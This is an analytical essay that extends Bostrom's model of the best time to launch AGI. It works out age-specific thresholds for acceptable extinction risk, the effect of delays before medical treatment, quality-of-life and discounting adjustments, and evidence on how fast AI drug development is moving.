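A ten-year delay is an arbitrary choice, since someone who prefers it to a launch today might like five or 15 years even better. In Bostrom's timing model the launch can happen at any time t, and the best t is the one that gives a person the most years of life on average. The risk of catastrophe falls steadily until then:

P(t) = p0 × e^(−rt).

Let p0 be the extinction risk from launching today and r the rate of safety progress. If p0 is 20% and the risk falls by 10% a year (r = 0.105), it drops to 18% after one year, 16.2% after two and 7% after ten. The first year of safety work lowers the risk by two percentage points, and the tenth lowers it by less than one.

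Meanwhile people keep dying at the rate m, which drops to m1 after a successful launch. The expected years of life from a launch at time t are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−mt))/m + e^(−mt) × (1 − P(t))/m1.

This is the fixed-delay formula with a constant death rate and a risk that depends on the launch date. The 1,400 years after a successful launch appear as 1/m1.

### The launch rule

Bostrom finds the best launch date by setting the derivative of E(t) to zero. Comparing what a person gains and loses by delaying the launch slightly gives the same result. These gains and losses are easiest to measure as yearly rates, expressed as shares of the 1,400-year prize.

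Two of the terms are the same as in the price of a one-year delay: the chance of dying before a successful launch, m(1 − P), and the extra ordinary life, m1. But waiting now also makes the launch safer, which is worth rP. So the person should keep waiting as long as

rP + m1 > m(1 − P).

Moving the terms with P to one side gives P(m + r) > m − m1. The person should therefore want the launch as soon as the risk is no higher than

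p* = (m − m1)/(m + r).

This is the breakeven probability when the alternative is to launch at the best later date. If today's risk is below it, the person should want to launch now. If not, and their death rate is constant, they should wait ln(p0/p*)/r years.

For anyone old or ill, m1 is too small to matter, and the threshold is close to m/(m + r). For the 85-year-old, with a death rate of 9% and a safety progress rate of 10.5%, the threshold is about 9/19.5, or 46%.

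Bostrom's representative person has a death rate of 2.5%, so at 10% yearly progress their threshold is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%. From a starting risk of 20%, the risk takes 8.1 months to fall to that threshold, and from 50% it takes 9.4 years. Both waits match Bostrom's table. One other entry in the table is wrong. With a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the wait should be 31.4 years, not 14.3, as a reader of the forum version found by recalculating it.

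The rule can favour a launch that is still very dangerous. The same reader pointed out that with a starting risk of 50% and progress of 5% a year, the representative person launches when the risk is still 32%, instead of waiting a few decades until it is near zero. Another year of safety work at that point would remove about 1.6 percentage points of risk, but the person would have a 1.7-point chance of dying that year and missing a successful launch. The extra year of ordinary life roughly makes up the difference.

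Rerunning the model every year won't postpone the launch forever, even though each run counts only the people then alive, as long as safety does improve. Suppose the model recommends a three-year delay today. By next year the risk will be lower while the threshold stays the same, so the remaining wait will be two years. For a real person the threshold also rises with age, which shortens the wait further.

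### Why very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch

From a starting risk of 50%, the representative person should want the launch immediately if the risk falls by 1% a year or less. If it falls by 10% a year, they should wait 9.4 years. Faster progress shortens the wait to 3.9 years at 50% a year, 1.7 years at 90% and just under a year at 99%.

When progress is slow, waiting buys too little safety to make up for the deaths. When it is fast, each month of waiting buys a lot, so the threshold is very low, but the risk soon drops below it. The longest wait from a 50% risk is about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by roughly 7.5% a year. (Bostrom's table also contains a case in which the person should never launch: a 99% risk that doesn't fall at all.)

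The table shows the threshold for a launch today at four rates of progress, using the reference death rates.

| Yearly fall in risk | 20-year-old | Bostrom's representative person | 85-year-old | Terminally ill patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6% | 69.3% | 89.2% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 0.3% | 18.6% | 45.7% | 90.4% |
| 50% | 0.04% | 3.4% | 11.4% | 59.0% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 3.7% | 30.3% |

Even the terminally ill patient should sometimes want the launch delayed. If the risk starts at 50% and work on the system reduces it at a rate of 90% a year, the best delay for them is two to three months, although about a fifth of such patients would die in that time.

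### The constant-death-rate trap

The rule should use each person's actual death rate, which gives the 20-year-old a threshold of 0.27%. Bostrom instead sets the death rate at one divided by the remaining life expectancy, so that 40 years left becomes 2.5% a year. For the 20-year-old, who has 59 years left, that method would give a death rate of 1.7% a year and a threshold of 13.3%, about fifty times higher.

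A constant death rate of 1.7% a year gives the right life expectancy but the wrong timing of deaths. It implies that 16% of 20-year-olds would die within ten years, when the real figure is under 1%. Because it moves many deaths from old age to earlier years, it makes an early launch seem more urgent for young people than it is.

If the risk starts at 20%, someone who relied on the 13.3% threshold would launch too early, after about four years, and would live roughly 1,210 more years on average. Waiting until the best time to launch would raise that average to about 1,350 years.

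For the 85-year-old, the same shortcut gives a death rate of 17% and a threshold of 61% instead of 46%, a smaller error in the same direction. The patient's result doesn't change, because their death rate is constant, as the shortcut assumes.

The problem also affects Bostrom's own results for the world as a whole, where the true death rate is about 0.75% a year. For a group of people with different death rates, the rule works with the average rate among those still alive, so the threshold at 10% yearly progress is 6%, about a third of the 18.6% in Bostrom's model. From a starting risk of 20%, the best delay for the average person at that rate would be about 11 years instead of 8.1 months. (It would be slightly shorter once the ageing of the people now alive is taken into account.)

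So the claim that optimal delays are usually short depends partly on an inflated death rate. Bostrom's later models add other reasons to launch sooner, such as better lives after the launch, which could shorten the optimal delay again.

### How long each person should wait

The launch rule itself doesn't need a constant death rate. If the rate is m(t), expected life from a launch at time t is the ordinary life lived until then plus S(t) × (1 − P(t)) × V, where S(t) is the chance of surviving the wait. Its derivative is

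S(t) × V × [m1 + rP(t) − m(t)(1 − P(t))].

The expression in brackets is the same balance of gains and losses as before, with the death rate at that moment in place of the constant. A person should therefore want the launch when

P(t) ≤ (m(t) − m1)/(m(t) + r).

The risk falls every year, while the highest risk the person would accept rises as they age. The best time to launch is when the two cross, which happens only once.

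The waiting times below assume that the risk falls by 10% a year and that death rates rise with age as they do in the 2024 table. The 20-year-old, the 85-year-old and the patient start from their reference rates.

| Person | Threshold today | Best wait if the risk is 20% today | Best wait if the risk is 50% today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-year-old | 0.3% | 23 years | 28 years |
| 40-year-old | 1.4% | 14 years | 19 years |
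| 50-year-old | 2.9% | 10 years | 15 years |
| 60-year-old | 7.1% | 6 years | 11 years |
| 70-year-old | 14% | 2 years | 7 years |
| 85-year-old | 46% | none | about 6 months |
| Terminally ill patient | 90% | none | none |

A 20-year-old should accept at most a 0.3% risk today, but they should not wait for the risk to fall that far. At 43 their death rate is more than twice the reference rate, and they should accept the 1.8% risk that remains after 23 years of work. If their death rate stayed at 0.1% for ever, they would do best to wait 41 years if the risk starts at 20% and 50 years if it starts at 50%. Assuming that a young person stays young is therefore also a mistake, but it makes them wait too long instead of not long enough.

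Starting with a risk of 50% instead of 20% adds only about five years to the wait of anyone aged 70 or under. If the risk falls by 10% a year, it takes less than nine years to drop from 50% to 20%, and the risk people would accept keeps rising in the meantime.

Nobody needs to hit the best date exactly. If the risk starts at 20%, the 20-year-old can expect 1,120 years from a launch today, about 1,300 from a launch in ten years and about 1,350 from a launch in 23, so most of the benefit of waiting comes in the first decade. Timing matters even less for the 85-year-old facing a 50% risk, whose life expectancy rises from 700 years to 703 with the ideal six-month wait.

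This also means that a person who cares a little about something besides their own lifespan can wait much longer while giving up only a modest share of their life expectancy. The reader who checked Bostrom's table calculated the delay if the representative person gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the delay would grow from eight months to 11 years, and the person could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

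### Binder's rule and selfish actors

Binder's 2021 model of humanity's survival had already produced nearly the same rule. There the background risk comes from threats such as nuclear war or a bioweapon, and the best time to launch is when the chance of success is growing, in proportion to its current level, at exactly the rate of this background risk. If the risk of the launch falls exponentially, humanity should launch when it reaches

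λ/(λ + r),

where λ is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. This is Bostrom's rule with m1 set to zero and λ in place of the death rate.

In Binder's example, a background risk of 0.1% a year and safety progress of 10% a year give a threshold of about 1%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

Binder added that most actors probably care more about their own survival, or that of their ideals or descendants, than about humanity's. Waiting endangers them more than it endangers humanity, so they will accept more risk from a launch. Binder's example was a government threatened by nuclear war, but old age has the same effect. The 20-year-old's death rate happens to equal the extinction rate in Binder's example, so a selfish 20-year-old would be at least as cautious as someone acting for humanity. A selfish 85-year-old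 would accept nearly fifty times as much risk.

Binder concluded from this that publishing a new safety technique could increase the danger to humanity if it made the launch safe enough for a selfish actor but not for everyone else. For example, a selfish 85-year-old in charge of an AI company would wait if the risk were 60%, but would launch if the technique cut it to 40%.

Without the technique, the same person would have launched a little later, when ordinary progress had brought the risk down to near 50%. So the technique makes things worse only if that delay would have given someone more patient the chance to take over or intervene.

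### A short pause once the system exists

Safety probably won't improve at a steady rate, because researchers can learn only a limited amount about a system before it exists. Bostrom's two-stage model therefore separates the years before AGI becomes available from any deliberate pause between then and full deployment.

Bostrom expects a burst of progress at the start of the pause, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with their work. In the main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year after that. These rates are assumptions. The model also includes impatience, better lives after the launch and diminishing returns to extra years.

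If AGI is available today, the best pause in Bostrom's first scenario is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. Safety progress slows down at each of these points. A slowdown suddenly raises the threshold for acceptable risk, so a launch that was too risky the day before may become acceptable even though the system is no safer.

If AGI is 20 years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then, the pause should never be longer than 3.6 months, because earlier work will have removed almost 90% of the risk by the time the system exists.

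When Bostrom also allows the first stage to be shortened, the best plan in many cases is to reach AGI sooner and then pause, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If AGI would normally take five years and the risk today is 20%, the best plan is to reach AGI immediately and launch after a 1.3-year pause.

Whether that is good advice depends heavily on age. The results below come from applying the plain launch rule to Bostrom's first scenario, without impatience or the other additions.

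| Person | Best pause if the risk is 20% when AGI arrives | Best pause if the risk is 50% when AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 20-year-old | nearly 20 years | nearly 30 years |
| 85-year-old | 3.6 months | about 15 months |
| Terminally ill patient | none | about 1 month |

A pause of about 16 months suits people between their late fifties and late seventies if the extinction risk starts at 20%, and people between about 70 and 86 if it starts at 50%.

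The pause Bostrom advises is much too short for the young, even though progress in the later years is slow. They would also have little reason to hurry towards AGI. Reaching it a year sooner would mean losing a year in which the risk falls by 5% or 10% and gaining one at the end of a long pause, when it falls by only 2%. The 85-year-old has a 41% chance of dying within five years and would benefit from both parts of Bostrom's advice.

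In another version of the model, developers don't know how dangerous the system is but can test it. They run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%, and the system's chance of failing equals the risk at that moment. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. Across Bostrom's eight scenarios, the effect of testing on the average launch date ranges from two years earlier to nearly two years later. Testing improves the expected result by at most 3.6%, partly because Bostrom assumes the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

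### How the thresholds compare with estimates of the real risk

Recent estimates of the danger range from almost 0% to almost 100%. Yudkowsky and Soares are at the top, nearly certain of doom. In the 2026 discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader put the risk of "AI ruin" well above 50% and thought any figure below 15% showed bad thinking. Another wrote that one could find experts and serious arguments for any figure from 1% to 99%. A third, who favours faster development, said their case for it depended largely on the risk being low. The essay *How reasonable is taking extinction risk* considers an AI lab that carries on despite believing the risk is at least 10%, and argues that the decision depends on what would happen otherwise.

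These are personal judgements, and the comments are especially informal, but they can be compared with the thresholds. If the risk of a launch today were 10% and safety work reduced it by 10% a year, people over about 65 would do best with an immediate launch. That age would rise to about 71 at a risk of 15% and about 88 at 50%. At 95%, even the terminally ill patient would do best to wait nearly six months, by which time more than a third of such patients would have died.

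Such comparisons are rough because the model uses the risk of a launch today, whereas people's estimates of extinction risk from AI usually cover the chance that it will happen at some point, after whatever safety work gets done in the meantime. Someone who says 10% might believe that a launch today would carry a 60% risk and that researchers will remove most of it. If so, only the terminally ill patient among the three people should want the launch today.

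The rate of safety progress matters just as much, and estimates of the risk don't include it. Suppose a 70-year-old believes that a launch today would carry a 20% risk. If safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year, their threshold is 25% and they should want the launch now. If it reduces the risk by 10% a year, their threshold is 14% and they should wait about two years. Two people of the same age who agree about the danger can therefore want different things, and the one who expects faster progress in safety research is the one who should wait.

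## How does a terminal illness differ from old age?

A terminally ill patient needs a cure for one disease within months. An 85-year-old can usually wait a few years but needs something much harder, because curing any single disease would leave the other effects of aging. The now-or-never thresholds, which are more than 99% for both people, don't reflect this difference because they are calculated as if a successful launch delivered everything at once. If treatment arrives five years after the launch and adds 20 years of life, the patient's threshold drops to about 12%, which is lower than the healthy 20-year-old's.

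### Cures and rejuvenation

The table compares the 85-year-old, who has six years left, with a terminally ill 40-year-old who, like the reference patient, has one year left on average. A healthy 40-year-old American has about 41 years left. The table covers four assumptions about what a successful launch delivers, all with no delay before treatment.

| What success delivers | Terminally ill 40-year-old: years left | Threshold | 85-year-old: years left | Threshold |
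|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cure for the 40-year-old's disease only | 41 | 97.6% | 6 | 0% |
| That cure, and death rates halved at every age | about 48 | 97.9% | about 9 | about 33% |
| Reversal of ageing, but no cure for the disease | 1 | 0% | 1,400 | 99.6% |
| Reversal of ageing and the cure | 1,400 | 99.9% | 1,400 | 99.6% |

An ordinary medical advance, a cure for their disease, would give the terminally ill 40-year-old back four decades. Ending ageing as well raises their threshold by only about two points. The 85-year-old's threshold is very high only if AI reverses ageing.

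Rejuvenation alone might not help the 40-year-old, because a tumour or an inherited metabolic disease could still kill someone with the body of a 20-year-old.

Nobody has yet reversed ageing in humans, so the 85-year-old is betting on the more speculative technology. But even if a successful launch had only a 1% chance of giving them 1,400 years, they could accept a 70% risk of extinction. They would be risking six years for an average gain of about 14, so the break-even risk is 14/(6 + 14), or 70%.

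### When treatment takes time to arrive

After a launch, someone still has to develop the treatment, test it, manufacture it and get it to the patient. Let D be the lag in years between the launch and usable treatment, and S(D) the person's chance of living that long. If the treatment adds g years to the life of anyone still alive to receive it, a successful launch is worth L + S(D) × g years, and the now-or-never threshold is

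p* = S(D)g / (L + S(D)g).

A catastrophe would take all the person's remaining years at the launch, but the gain comes only if they survive the lag.

With a five-year lag, the terminally ill patient has a 0.7% (e⁻⁵) chance of living to benefit. If treatment adds 20 years, success raises their life expectancy from 1 year to 1 + 0.0067 × 20 = 1.135 years, so the threshold is 1 − 1/1.135, or 11.9%. If survivors can instead expect 1,400 years, success raises the patient's life expectancy to 10.4 years (0.99 during the lag plus 0.0067 × 1,400 afterwards), and the threshold is 90.4%.

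| Lag | Patient's chance of living to benefit | Patient's threshold, 1,400 years | Patient's threshold, 20 extra years | 85-year-old's threshold, 20 extra years | 20-year-old's threshold, 20 extra years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.9% | 95% | 77% | 25% |
| 1 year | 37% | 99.8% | 88% | 75% | 25% |
| 3 years | 5% | 98.6% | 50% | 72% | 25% |
| 5 years | 0.7% | 90.4% | 12% | 66% | 25% |
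| 10 years | 0.005% | 6.0% | 0.1% | 43% | 25% |

How the three people's thresholds rank depends on S(D)/L, their chance of living to benefit divided by the years they are risking. The patient's threshold falls below the 85-year-old's when the lag reaches about two years, and below the 20-year-old's at about four. Raising the prize to 1,400 years barely changes these crossing points. With that prize and a five-year lag, the patient's threshold is still the lowest at 90.4%, compared with 95.8% for the 20-year-old and 99.3% for the 85-year-old.

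Among people with constant death rates, the threshold is highest for those whose average remaining life equals the lag before the treatment arrives. People with much less time will probably die before then, and people with much more have more to lose. Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs, is an example of a slower fatal disease. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. If their death rate is constant, a treatment that arrives in five years and adds 20 years of life would justify a risk of 55% to 59%, about five times the reference patient's limit.

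### Arguments made on behalf of the dying

The common argument for launching AI quickly, that people are dying now and cannot wait, works for someone with a year to live only if treatment follows the launch within a year or two. If treatment arrived five years after the launch and added 20 years of life, a launch with a 20% risk of extinction would be against the patient's interest. They would be risking their last year for a treatment that 99.3% of such patients would not live to receive.

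Speed also becomes less valuable to them. With the five-year lag, bringing a safe launch forward by a month is worth about one percentage point of extinction risk if they gain 20 years of life, and about seven points if they gain 1,400 years. It would be worth eight points if the cure came immediately.

Delaying the launch still leads to more deaths, even if treatment arrives years afterwards. If treatment always comes five years after the launch, launching a day sooner makes it available a day sooner and saves the people who would have died that day. Many of them are healthy today, or have a disease that will take years to kill them. The argument for launching sooner is therefore mostly about future patients, whose risk thresholds today are those of people with several years or decades to lose.

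Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly, because many new treatments need extensive clinical trials and then more time to reach patients worldwide. Superintelligence might shorten both steps, but Bostrom's models include neither.

### A simulation from 2023

One earlier model did include a lag. In 2023 a pseudonymous forum contributor, born in 2001 and living in the United States, ran many simulations of their own future. Until AGI arrived, they faced the death rates in the official US life table for men. The date of AGI came from a public forecast with a median of 2034, and the chance of surviving it came from the contributor's own, fairly pessimistic estimates. If humanity survived, AGI had an 80% chance of eventually solving ageing, after a lag that averaged five years, during which people kept dying at the old rates.

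| Outcome for someone born in 2001 | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Lives to see ageing solved | 43% |
| Dies because of AGI | 35% |
| Survives AGI, but ageing is never solved | 11% |
| Dies before AGI | 10% |
| Survives AGI but dies before ageing is solved | 1% |

The lag made almost no difference to this young person. The earlier people were born, the more likely they were to die before AGI. For anyone born after about 1970, the two most likely outcomes were dying because of AGI and living to see ageing solved. A second run used later AGI dates, with a median of 2056, and a risk that fell from 15% in 2023 to 1% by 2060. The chance of dying because of AGI then dropped to between 1% and 4% for most people, and dying before AGI became one of the two most likely outcomes.

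Given these results, the contributor still thought safety work and healthy living were better choices than speeding up AI, even for the vast majority of purely selfish people.

The five-year average drew the sharpest objection. One commenter called it "an extremely wild claim", arguing that attempts to slow ageing even in parts of the body had achieved very little and that experiments on ageing require people to age. The contributor had chosen the figure because they thought solving ageing mainly takes intellectual work, which AGI would make cheap, but said they were very unsure about it.

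A terminally ill patient's threshold depends on the distribution of the lag as well as its average. The simulation used an exponential distribution, in which the treatment is most likely to arrive immediately after the launch. With an average lag of five years, the treatment arrives at a rate of 0.2 a year while the patient dies at a rate of 1 a year, so the patient has a 0.2/1.2, or 17%, chance of living to receive it. If the lag were exactly five years, that chance would be only 0.7%. With 20 extra years to gain, the patient's threshold would be 77% with the exponential lag and 12% with the fixed one.

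Some minimum delay seems unavoidable. If treatment took at least two years and then arrived at random, three years later on average, the mean wait would still be five years, but the patient's chance of benefiting would be 3.4% and their threshold would be 40%. The chance of a very fast cure therefore matters much more to someone this ill than the average forecast does.

### How long treatments take now

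Companies can already find candidate drugs faster with AI. Insilico Medicine (2026), a biotechnology company, reports taking 12 to 18 months on average to reach a candidate ready for preclinical testing, compared with two and a half to four years by traditional methods. The later stages have hardly sped up. Insilico's chief executive told reporters that "you're moving with the speed of traffic" in those stages (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

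Insilico's most advanced drug, rentosertib, treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and both its biological target and its molecule came from AI. According to Proffitt, Insilico identified the target at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030, almost eleven years later. At this disease's survival rates, about 2% to 16% of patients diagnosed when the work began would live that long. Insilico ultimately wants to treat ageing itself, but acknowledges that its laboratory results do not establish rentosertib as an anti-ageing therapy.

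No AI-discovered drug had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill whose developers used physics simulations and machine learning, though the head of research at the company that discovered it rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". The compound dates from 2020, and pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) puts the FDA's decision in mid-March 2027. Development will have taken six or seven years, even though the drug's main trials could measure success after only 16 weeks.

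The industry's median time from first human trial to the end of clinical development reached ten years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). It was 8.9 years in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), and patient enrolment time rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps between trials grew by three months.

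So far AI has affected which drugs succeed more than how fast they are developed. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small companies passed Phase I, the first safety tests in people, well above the rate for comparable programmes without AI. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, where researchers look for signs that a drug works. The sample was small, and Roland found no effect yet on overall speed. A higher success rate still helps patients, because fewer years go into drugs that fail.

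### How much faster could it get?

These figures describe today's AI and today's rules, and a transformative AI might change both. The sharpest disagreement is over clinical trials. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, speculated in an interview that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, argues that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier. Recruiting patients at many hospitals and satisfying unclear regulations take time no matter how good the drug is. According to an extract in Marginal Revolution's 2026 post of the same title, the outcomes that matter most in chronic disease, such as disability, can also take years or decades to appear.

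Much of the present delay is administrative rather than biological. The FDA's commissioner said that 45% of the time between a Phase I trial and an application for approval is "dead time" spent on paperwork and other administration, according to Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* (2026). Another official thought that AI could cut total trial time by 20% to 40%. In April 2026 the FDA announced two trials that report results to it in real time, and it eventually aims to remove the pauses between phases.

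A 40% cut would still leave about six of the ten years, and the reference patient's threshold for 20 extra years would be under 5%. But rentosertib's trials suggest the process could be much shorter. Its Phase II trial treated patients for 12 weeks, and its Phase III trial will treat them for 52. If developers could enrol everyone immediately and ran the trials without a gap, the two would take about 15 months. At that lag, the patient's threshold is 85%. So most of the disagreement about the lag is about how much of the time outside treatment AI could eliminate.

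There are also limits to how much AI could speed up the research that comes before the trials. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that advanced AI will compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, but expects smaller gains in fields that need slow experiments, including drug development. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) estimates that future AI might speed up mental tasks as much as 100 times and physical tasks 25 times. The eight senior researchers consulted for the study doubted that AI could speed up experiments that much. In two projects it lists, experiments took about a third of the total time. If AI did everything else instantly but did not speed up the experiments, such a project would finish only about three times faster.

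Ageing is probably harder for AI to treat than a terminal illness. *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, a forum post, argues that even superintelligence would lack the detailed biological data it needed, and that finding out whether an anti-ageing treatment was safe would take years to decades. One reader replied that superintelligence could run trillions of miniature laboratory experiments, test treatments on short-lived animals and perhaps simulate human biology. The poster thought this piled one assumption on another. The reader did not expect a quick and easy cure for death, but found it plausible that aligned superintelligence could quickly develop a treatment for ageing.

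A long wait for rejuvenation lowers the 85-year-old's threshold less than a short wait for a cure lowers the terminally ill 40-year-old's. If reversing ageing took 15 years after the launch and added 1,400 years of life, the 85-year-old would have a 5% chance of receiving it and a threshold of about 92%. If the cure took five years and restored 40 years of life, the 40-year-old would have a threshold of 21%.

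### Treatment before proof

A dying person need not wait for a treatment to be approved. The reader who defended rapid progress on ageing pointed out that many people would accept an unproven treatment if they would otherwise die soon. The post's author expected the first several thousand patients given tiny cancer-removing robots to die "in surprising and gruesome ways".

The formula can account for both points. Suppose the reference patient could try an experimental treatment one year after the launch, with a 10% chance of gaining 20 years and no effect otherwise. Their threshold would be 42%, compared with 12% for a proven treatment after five years. For someone this ill, getting a treatment early can therefore matter more than knowing that it works, while a healthy 20-year-old has good reason to wait for the evidence.

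An even faster real case was that of KJ, a baby diagnosed shortly after birth with a severe inherited disorder that prevents the body from clearing ammonia. Researchers designed and made a gene-editing treatment for KJ alone within six months of the birth, as *CRISPR Technology* recounts, and gave the first dose at about seven months. KJ then tolerated more protein and needed less medication. The FDA had reviewed the treatment plan in one week, according to the Oligonucleotide Therapeutics Society.

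With a six-month lag, the reference patient would have a 61% chance of living to be treated, and the threshold for 20 extra years would be 92%. But KJ's doctors knew exactly which genetic fault to correct. AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026) describes the FDA's draft rules for such treatments, which cover ultra-rare diseases with a specific, identified abnormality. Most dying people have cancers, heart disease or other conditions that are much harder to trace to one fault.

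The rules and KJ's treatment exist without transformative AI, so only the treatments that a launch adds or brings forward are a reason to accept its risk.

### When the prognosis is uncertain

A prognosis of one year is an average, and the spread around it matters when a treatment is years away. Suppose nine patients in ten have a fast form of a disease and live less than seven months on average, while one in ten has a slow form and lives five years on average. The average across all patients is still one year, but the chance of surviving a five-year wait rises from 0.7% to 3.7%. The highest extinction risk a patient could accept for 20 extra years then rises from 12% to 42%, almost entirely because the patient might have the slow form.

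The same uncertainty makes patients slightly more cautious when the alternative is a later launch, because they have a better chance of living to see it. If the alternative is a safe launch in five years that brings an immediate cure, the highest extinction risk they could accept for launching today falls from 99.3% to about 96%.

The possibility of a misdiagnosis is also a reason for caution. If the terminally ill 40-year-old had a 5% chance of being healthy after all, their life expectancy would be three years instead of one. They would then need a 7.3% chance of success, up from 2.4%, to gamble on an immediate cure.

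### Illness that lowers quality more than length

Many illnesses make life worse for decades without shortening it much. Imagine a 40-year-old with severe chronic pain who expects 35 more years and values each at half a healthy year. An immediate cure that added no time would double the value of their remaining life, so they could accept a 50% risk if the alternative were never launching. If the cure took five years to arrive, they could still accept 46%, because they would almost certainly live to benefit.

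They could also wait for a safer launch, though they would lose half a healthy year for each year they waited. If a safe launch would bring the cure in ten years, they should accept at most a 14% risk from launching today, leaving aside the small chance of dying before then. The terminally ill patient, facing the same delay, should accept up to 99.9%.

Outsiders may overestimate how much ill people would risk for better health. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who would make decisions for them systematically underestimated this reluctance. A patient who would give up at most a month values a year in their present condition at least eleven-twelfths as much as a healthy year, and so should accept at most about an 8% risk of death for a cure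 that added no years.

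## How do quality of life, impatience and diminishing returns to extra years change the thresholds?

Impatience makes the biggest difference, mostly to the young. A 20-year-old who cares 3% less about each year than the one before should accept a risk of about 17%, instead of 96%, if the alternative is never launching. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the highest risk they should accept to launch today, rather than wait while safety improves by 10% a year, rises from 0.3% to 11.5%. The thresholds for launching today hardly change for the 85-year-old and the patient. Diminishing returns to extra years lower every threshold, but only moderately unless the value of a long life has a ceiling.

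### Better years instead of more years

Let q0 be the quality of a year of life before the launch and q1 its quality afterwards. The now-or-never threshold becomes

p* = 1 − (q0 × L)/(q1 × V).

If success makes life better without making it longer, V equals L and the formula simplifies to 1 − q0/q1. Someone whose life would become twice as good could accept a 50% risk, and someone whose life would become ten times as good could accept 90%. Age affects the threshold only when success changes the length of life, so these figures are the same for a person with 59 years left and a person with one. In both cases, the catastrophe would take all the remaining years and success would improve all of them.

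A reader of the forum version of Bostrom's paper doubted that most people want extreme longevity, and asked whether any of the models could represent someone who places no value on it. The short formula can, and such a person's threshold then depends only on how much they expect life to improve. It is zero if they expect no improvement.

If AI success both lengthens and improves life, the improvement in quality narrows the gap between the risk thresholds of young and old people. The table assumes that success adds 20 years of life.

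| Quality of life after success | 20-year-old | Bostrom's representative person | 85-year-old | Terminally ill patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 25.3% | 33.3% | 76.9% | 95.2% |
| Twice as good | 62.7% | 66.7% | 88.5% | 97.6% |
| Ten times as good | 92.5% | 93.3% | 97.7% | 99.5% |

With a gain to 1,400 years, quality has little left to add. Doubling it moves the representative person from 97.1% to 98.6%.

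The thresholds depend on quality of life only through the ratio q1/q0, so halving present quality has the same effect as doubling future quality. Suppose a comfortable life today has a quality of 1 and a successful launch would give everyone a quality of 2. A 20-year-old whose present quality is 0.5 would then have a ratio of 4. If the launch also added 20 years of life, that person could accept an 81% risk, compared with 63% for a comfortable 20-year-old with the same gain in years. This illustrates Bostrom's point that people whose lives are going badly have less to lose, though it assumes that the gains reach them.

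Quality of life could also fall. Another forum reader wrote that many people with conservative views find the prospect of such a transformed society repellent. A 20-year-old offered 20 extra years should refuse any risk unless the new life is at least 75% as good as the old one (59 remaining years divided by 79), while the threshold for the 85-year-old is 23%.

### What impatience does to 1,400 years

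The time discount rate ρ measures how much less a person cares about a year simply because it is later. At an annual rate of 3%, a year of life 23 years away counts half as much as one now, and a year a century away counts about 5% as much. People ordinarily prefer good things early because they may not live to enjoy them later, but Bostrom excludes this reason from ρ, since the death rate already covers it.

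At this rate, the 1,400 years after a successful launch are worth only 1/(m1 + ρ), or about 33 present-day years. Even an endless life would be worth only 33.3, so extending life further would add almost nothing. This is one reason Bostrom could tell a critic of the 1,400-year figure that the fuller models would not always favour an immediate launch even if people lived for a billion years.

Impatience reduces the value of an ordinary lifespan much less, because more of its years come soon. The 20-year-old's 59 years are worth about 27 present-day years, and the 85-year-old's six are worth a little over five. The now-or-never thresholds are therefore about 17% for the 20-year-old (1 − 27/32.6), 84% for the 85-year-old and 97% for the patient. Halving the discount rate to 1.5% raises the 20-year-old's threshold only to about 40%.

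The claim that a young person should accept almost any risk rather than forgo the technology thus depends on their caring about distant centuries nearly as much as about next year. Bostrom's own results show a similar reversal for the representative person. If waiting brings no safety progress, a patient person launches immediately even at a 95% risk, but a person with a 3% discount rate never launches at a 50% risk. At that discount rate, the switch from launching to never launching comes at a risk of about 44%.

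### The launch rule with impatience and quality

When safety keeps improving, the calculation again compares the gains and losses from a slightly later launch, as in the undiscounted rule. The prize is now worth q1/(m1 + ρ). Waiting costs the person a share m + ρ of it each year, to the extent that the launch would have succeeded: they may die first, and if they live they still get everything later. In return, the launch becomes safer and they live an ordinary year. Setting the two sides equal gives

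p* = [m + ρ − (q0/q1)(m1 + ρ)]/(m + ρ + r).

With no impatience and no change in quality, this is the undiscounted rule. The table shows the highest risk each person should accept today if safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year.

| Person | Neither preference | Life twice as good | 3% impatience | Both | 3% impatience, unlimited quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-year-old | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 22.7% |
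| Bostrom's representative person | 18.6% | 18.9% | 15.1% | 24.7% | 34.3% |
| 85-year-old | 45.7% | 45.9% | 39.6% | 46.4% | 53.2% |
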